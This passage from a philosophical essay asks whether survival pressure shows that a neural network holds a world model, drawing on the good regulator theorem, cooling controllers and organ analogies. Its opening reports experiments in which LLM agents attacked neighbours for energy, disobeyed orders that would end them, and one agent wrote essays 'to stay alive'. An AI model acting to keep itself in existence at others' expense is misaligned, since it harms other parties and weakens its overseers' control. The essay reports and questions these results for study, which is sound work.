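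In one test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units of energy each and there was no food. Agents based on GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and those based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials, so 83% would mean five out of six.

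In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed a poison zone that would kill the agents, four models complied in only a third of trials, while three others, including Claude Sonnet 4, always complied.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival strategies from human writing, which is plausible because people write a great deal about staying alive. It is less clear that the models have "genuine survival instincts", as they call them. When they added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They take the fall as a sign that GPT-4o's earlier attacks reflected a real instinct, but it fits at least as well with GPT-4o continuing whatever kind of story the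 prompt suggests. They leave open whether the agents had goals or were matching patterns.

Even if an agent really wanted to survive, that would not be self-maintenance. Survival behaviour is action that seems aimed at staying in existence, whereas self-maintenance depends on what the action does to the system. In the simulation, energy was a number in a program, which removed "dead" agents from the grid but left their models' weights unchanged. An actor who runs from a staged fire behaves as if his life depends on it, but running does nothing to keep him alive. Conversely, a person on hunger strike refuses food while her cells go on repairing her body.

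OpenLife uses real money, which ties an agent's survival behaviour more closely to its upkeep, but an agent can still act to survive without covering its own costs. In *170 Essays, 1 Sale*, the agent sami says that it had been writing to stay alive, and that this had turned into keeping the writing going. Its essays were survival behaviour, but the researchers' allowance paid for nearly all of its upkeep.

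A newer experiment by the company Emergence AI suggests that the choice of model can greatly affect whether agents survive in a simulation. According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiment, the company set up five identical virtual towns, each with ten agents who had to earn credits or die. All the agents survived the 15 days in the town that used only Claude and in the Gemini town, although the Gemini town had 683 crimes. The GPT agents discussed plans to cooperate but did not earn enough, and all died within seven days. The Grok agents lasted four days. The report describes only one town for each model, so chance may account for part of the difference. The models' training probably affected how long the simulated agents lasted, but the company kept the real computers running for all five towns.

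## Whether a requirement on the whole reaches the network's representations

Even if a company or an AI agent maintains itself and has to model its surroundings, the model might be in its accounts, its notes or the heads of its staff. According to premise 4, the localisation step, the model is in the learned representations of a neural network. The good regulator theorem looks like the best support for this step, because it concerns one part of a system, the regulator.

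### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby divide a situation into a regulator, the rest of the system, and the disturbances that affect them. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the regulator consists of the variables in his brain. The bird and the gun belong to the rest of the system, and the disturbances include the wind and the angle at which the bird flies past. The regulator's actions R and the events S in the rest of the system together determine an outcome Z. In their proof, regulation succeeds when the entropy of Z is as low as possible, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

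In a toy example, a data centre's chips produce low or high heat with equal probability, and a controller runs the fans slowly or fast. The room is at the right temperature if the fan speed matches the heat, too cold if the fans run too fast, and too hot if they run too slowly. If the controller picks a speed at random, the temperature is right half the time, too cold a quarter of the time and too hot a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the speed always matches the heat, the temperature is always right and its entropy is zero.

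The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same S with different actions that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it was not optimal. For each S, then, all of its actions must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without loss. This leaves a rule h that assigns one action to each S. In the toy data centre, h assigns slow fans to low heat and fast fans to high heat. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator with such a rule to be a model of the system.

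This is a very weak sense of "model". John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator could copy its input to its output and still qualify. A rule that ignores its input qualifies too. Suppose the controller can also switch the fans off, which makes the room too hot at either level of heat. If it always keeps them off, the outcome is always the same, so the entropy is zero and the controller counts as optimal even though the chips overheat. Conant and Ashby mention that very different outcomes can give the same entropy, but they set such ties aside to simplify the proof.

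The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Other regulators may do equally well without being models, though Conant and Ashby call them unnecessarily complex. Wentworth adds that the regulator in the proof knows S perfectly, so it has nothing to work out or remember. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, researchers have cited Conant and Ashby's paper more than 1,700 times, but people still dispute whether it shows the claim in its title.

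In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of an internal model includes systems that do not use one. On Thobani's account, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

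The localisation step has an even more basic problem, because Conant and Ashby assume that someone has already identified the regulator. In their hunter example, they separate the hunter's brain from his gun before the proof begins, so the theorem cannot show which part of a company does the regulating.

### How later versions repair it

Wentworth first gives the regulator some data X from which S can be worked out, instead of S itself. Its best action is still a function of S, but this is no longer trivial because the regulator receives only X. If the data are imperfect, the best action depends on the probabilities of the different states given X. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows for random influences and for a regulator that observes only part of its environment. These versions show that a good regulator behaves as if it first estimated S and then acted on the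 estimate, but not that it makes the estimate internally.

To get an internal model, Wentworth adds four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions on average.
2. Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to keep some of the early information until it decides.
3. It keeps as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can set it many different tasks. For any two different sets of probabilities about the system, at least one task must call for different actions.

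Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must be equivalent to p(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the early data.

Suppose a data centre's controller receives a weather forecast in the evening and decides in the morning whether to hire an extra cooler. The cooler costs $7,000 and prevents $10,000 of damage if the day is hot, so it is worth hiring if the chance of a hot day is above 70%. If this is the only decision the controller ever makes, it needs to store only one bit overnight, to record whether the chance was above 70%. But if the cooler's price might be anything up to $10,000, the controller has to store the probability itself. For instance, a 61% chance of a hot day justifies paying $6,050, but a 60% chance does not. The controller can discard the rest of the forecast, such as the wind speed.

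This memory is a model in a much more useful sense, although the result does not establish how the regulator encodes the probability. The conditions are also hard to meet, because few companies or machines make perfect decisions and many can store far more than they need.

Virgo and colleagues take a different approach, with weaker conditions and another notion of model. They start with an agent that has states x, an environment that has states y, and a "good set" G of combinations of the two. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the agent and environment together never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in state x, an observer can then attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

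ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

They prove that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input, and that the agent's goal is always satisfied according to those beliefs. Suppose the heat in the toy data centre alternates between low and high every hour, and a timer changes the fan speed to match. R then contains two combinations, a slow fan with low heat and a fast fan with high heat. An observer can interpret the slow setting as a belief that the heat is low.

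Another operator might run the fans at full speed all the time. This also works if the good set only requires the room not to be too hot, but the only attributed belief is then that the heat is either low or high. Virgo and colleagues accept that such models are trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which does its job without any changing internal state. They contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with each new clue.

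Their theorem comes close to the persistence argument because it also covers a system that regulates itself. They suggest that G could be the set of states in which the system still exists. But the observer chooses the agent and its boundary. If the agent is a company, x is the joint state of its staff, accounts and weights, and the belief ψ(x) belongs to that whole combination. To attribute beliefs to the network, the observer has to treat the network as the agent and the staff as part of its environment. A deployed network's fixed weights have only one state, so on their own the theorem gives them the same trivial model as the doorstop. The activations change, but the theorem gives them an informative model only if keeping the whole system in G depends on those changes.

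### The controller that keeps a data centre cool

Temperature is the clearest example of something a data centre has to regulate, and the cooling controller regulates it. Conant and Ashby use a cow to illustrate two kinds of regulation. The cow's brain can make its muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after its blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin can also detect cold air before the blood cools, and so prevent the fall in temperature.

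Phaidra (2026), which sells control software, describes the same difference in data centres. Conventional controllers wait for the coolant to warm up, which delays their response by three to five minutes. Operators therefore keep the building colder than necessary, like the operator who always runs the fans at full speed. Phaidra's learned controller uses the chips' power consumption as an early warning. In tests that included a cluster training language models, the company reports a delay of under ten seconds and temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller. These claims come from a vendor's press release, but they show why prediction would be valuable.

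Google's data centres are an older and more detailed case. DeepMind (2016) trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computers. It trained other networks to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check an action before recommending it. At first, people carried out the recommendations.

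*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, its networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions that break safety limits or whose effects are too uncertain, then picks the remaining action that should use the least energy. Over nine months, the gain in cooling efficiency over past performance grew from 12% to about 30%. The system also learned to use cold winter weather to produce colder water, which surprised the operators.

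These networks meet Thobani's stricter standard because they predict variables in the building and the system uses the predictions to decide what to do. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also built a controller around a neural network, which learns representations of a server room's states and of possible actions. They report that the controller saved 14–21% of cooling energy in 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, without breaching safety limits. If a persistence argument about a data centre applies to any learned representations, it applies to those in controllers like these.

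But a data centre's need for cooling does not require such a network. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller that learned a linear model of a data centre and successfully cooled a large commercial system. Operators of Google's system can also return control to fixed rules at any time. If someone scrambled the network's weights and the safety checks caught the fault, the rules would take over. The energy bill would rise, but the servers would keep running. The learned representations therefore contribute more to the data centre's efficiency than to its survival.

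The wider evidence is also limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from working data centres, and that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

Even the successful cases concern a narrow subject. A cooling network represents pumps, temperatures and the load on the chips, most of which are inside the data centre, whereas the persistence argument requires a model of what lies outside S. The cooling network is also separate from any language model on the same machines. The language model affects cooling only through the heat it produces, so its knowledge of French grammar, for example, is irrelevant.

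### Two places for the same bit

A company has many more parts that could hold the information it needs. In the invented company from the discussion of viability, the weights held the only copy of one bit, whether customers mainly wanted help with programming or writing. Now suppose the support staff have learned the same bit. Whenever a customer sends back an answer, the staff rewrite it to suit the kind of customer they believe the company has. To keep the example simple, suppose also that this belief never changes and that they correct answers quickly enough to prevent any loss of business.

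| What someone scrambles | Chance that the company survives three years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0 |
| The weights only | 0.95 | 0 |
| The staff's knowledge only | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both, so that they still agree with each other | 0.775 | 0.175 |

If only the weights are wrong, the staff correct the answers. If only the staff are wrong, customers have no reason to send anything back, so the staff's mistake does no harm. If both are wrong, the company's chance of survival falls to 0.60. Scrambling the company as a whole leaves its two copies of the bit in agreement, so both are wrong half the time, and the average is 0.775. (If someone scrambled each copy separately, both would be wrong only a quarter of the time, and the cost would be about 0.09.)

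The company as a whole scores 0.175 in this example, as it did when only the weights held the bit. It would also score 0.175 if the weights were random and only the staff held the bit. The score shows that the company depends on knowing its customers, but not how much, if anything, the network has learned about them.

An investigator can tell these arrangements apart by scrambling one part at a time. If the staff alone hold the bit, scrambling their knowledge causes a loss of 0.175 and scrambling the weights causes none. The two-holder company needs a further test, because scrambling either copy alone causes no loss. The investigator has to disable the staff's corrections before scrambling the weights. This works, but it is an experiment on the company's parts, and it would locate the information even if the company did not maintain itself.

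Real companies probably have a lot of this kind of duplication. Customers' needs show up in sales figures, complaints and market research as well as in the model's training data. Duplication also makes a company more likely to survive, which is some reason to expect it.

### The brain as an organ and the language model as an organ

A defender of the localisation step can point to the human brain. It cannot feed itself or repair its own blood vessels, and it would die within minutes if the heart stopped, yet it models the world on behalf of the whole body. Conant and Ashby described it as a regulator "for its owner's survival", and inferred that a brain that regulates well must learn by forming models of its environment. A network that a company maintains might model the world in the same way.

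This is a good reply to anyone who rejects premise 4 merely because the network depends on others. It makes the question whether the network is an organ of the company. A part is an organ of a whole, in the sense that matters here, if it meets two conditions:

1. Its operation contributes to the upkeep of the whole.
2. The whole maintains it because of that contribution.

A tumour fails condition 1, although the body supplies it with blood, and a hospital ventilator fails condition 2 because the patient's body does not maintain it. The brain meets both conditions. It controls breathing and helps the animal find food, and animals evolved to spend energy on brains because brains help them survive.

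Some commercial language models also meet both conditions, because their revenue helps keep the developer going and the developer keeps them running for that reason. The evidence for condition 2 may even be better in a company than in an animal, since managers often write down why they keep a product. A model that earns almost nothing while a sponsor covers the bills fails condition 1.

But an organ can meet both conditions without being the part that models the environment. The heart meets them, but it isn't where a bird remembers the location of its food. A bakery's oven also meets them without modelling the bakery's environment. For the food-storing bird, biologists have evidence about the brain itself, because a bird with a damaged hippocampus still hides food but has trouble finding it again.

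The answer depends on whether the language model regulates the company's dealings with its environment. In a typical developer, managers set prices, hire staff and rent chips, while the language model turns prompts into answers. In that role, it is more like lactase than a brain. The enzyme's shape fits the sugar it splits, but few people would say that the enzyme contains a model of milk. If the developer let the language model forecast demand and set prices, the language model would be much more like a brain, and Wentworth's conditions might begin to apply.

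Unlike the needs of the other candidates, the developer's need for revenue can partly explain what is in a model's weights. The developer trains its own models, so it can choose training data and methods that produce models customers will pay for. The agents in the OpenLife experiment used models that others had trained, so their needs could not explain what those models had learned.

### What a company needs to know and what a network has learned

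Comparing what the company needs with what the network represents shows how much the requirement explains. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the "semantic content" of a system's state as the probabilities it implies about the environment after every correlation that doesn't affect the system's survival has been scrambled. For a bird that stores food, this includes where the food probably is, given the state of the bird's brain. For the company in the toy example, it is whether customers want programming or writing.

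A real developer needs to track demand, the price of chips and electricity, its competitors' products, and the law, but much of this is missing from its language model. Fixed weights cannot contain this morning's sales or the company's current bank balance, which are in its accounts. The network also has many representations that the company seems not to need, such as the feature for "rabbit" that helped Claude plan a rhyme, or whatever lets a model conjugate Latin verbs.

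A defender can reply that customers ask about everything. Someone who wants help with Latin may cancel a subscription if the verbs are wrong, so Latin affects revenue. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula supports this reply, because it counts any information whose loss changes viability. But each item would contribute very little. If the company's loss of 0.175 were spread evenly over a million facts, each fact would account for less than one five-millionth of the company's chance of survival. The persistence argument might explain why the network knows many useful things, but it could hardly predict that Latin would be among them.

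Survival also depends on what customers will pay for, which is not always the truth. A company that sells horoscopes needs a model that can predict what its readers like to hear, and accurate astronomy may add nothing. Even where customers want correct answers, a company might provide them by having a simple program search a large library. It would still need the information, but not in the form of learned representations.

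Human brains raise the same difficulty. People know chess openings and the plots of novels, which they don't need in order to survive. A persistence argument would support the claim that human brains represent food and danger, but would give little support to claims about chess. Neuroscientists can still study a player's knowledge of chess directly, as researchers can study a network's knowledge of Latin.

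### The candidates against the four premises

The table applies all four premises to the six candidates for S. "No support" means the argument stops at premise 1 for that candidate.

| Candidate for S | 1. It keeps itself in existence | 2. It must carry information about its environment | 3. The information is a model | 4. The model is in the network's learned representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
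| The stored model | No | No support | No support | Yes, if there is a model at all, because S contains nothing else |
| The running model | No | No support | No support | Largely, though the conversation could hold part of it |
| The model with its serving infrastructure | Only some of its software, for short periods | Plausible for the load and the weather | Yes in some cooling controllers; elsewhere it may be trivial | Possibly in a cooling network, but not in the language model |
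| The developer | Yes, in a weaker sense than a cell | Plausible for demand and costs | Plausible, but the theorems allow a trivial model | Not shown, because staff and records can hold it |
| The developer with its suppliers | Yes, with more of the upkeep inside | Plausible | Plausible, with the same limit | Not shown, and there are more places to look |
| An AI agent that must pay its own running costs | Not so far; its files might if it earned enough | Plausible for its customers | Possibly | More likely in its notes, unless it retrains or selects its model |

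Premises 1 and 4 are hard to satisfy together, because the people who do the upkeep bring their own knowledge into the system. The agent comes closest to satisfying both, because if it earned enough to cover its costs and retrained its own network, it would be small and would have shaped what the network learned.

### Arguments from competence

Another kind of argument is that a system that performs well on enough different tasks in an environment must carry information about that environment. Wentworth's repaired theorem has this form, since it requires good decisions over many possible tasks and does not involve survival. Virgo and colleagues cite related work by Richens and colleagues (2025) on extracting world models from agents trained on multiple tasks.

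Suppose a network can give the distance between any two of 1,000 towns. Its operator disconnects it from the internet, takes away its notes and lets nobody correct its answers. If it still gets the distances right, the information must be in the network, because no other source is left. In the same experiment on a company, the information could also be in the staff or the filing cabinets. By testing the network alone, an argument from competence avoids the separate step of locating the information.

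The example also shows how a competence argument can support the conclusion that a network has something like a map, as well as the information in it. There are 499,500 pairs of towns, but their positions on a flat map take only 1,997 numbers. That is two for each town, minus three because sliding the whole map in either direction or turning it changes no distances. Limited space therefore favours learning the positions and calculating the distances, whereas a network with plenty of space could memorise the whole table of distances.

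Wentworth's theorem can't be used to tell whether a network has the map or the table, because both contain the same information about how the towns are arranged. It also assumes the best possible decisions with the least possible memory, and real networks achieve neither. One commenter on Wentworth's post concludes that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. To find out whether a network uses a map, researchers still have to look inside it, for instance by changing a suspected representation of one town's position and checking whether all the distances to that town change accordingly.

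Many companies probably stay in business because customers pay for competent answers, and competent answers require a network that carries the right information. This connects the two kinds of argument, but survival is the weakest evidence in the combined argument. A developer with a poor model can last for years on investors' money, and BLOOM's weights could do exactly as much after its developers had disbanded as before. Anyone who wants to know how competent a network is can test it directly.
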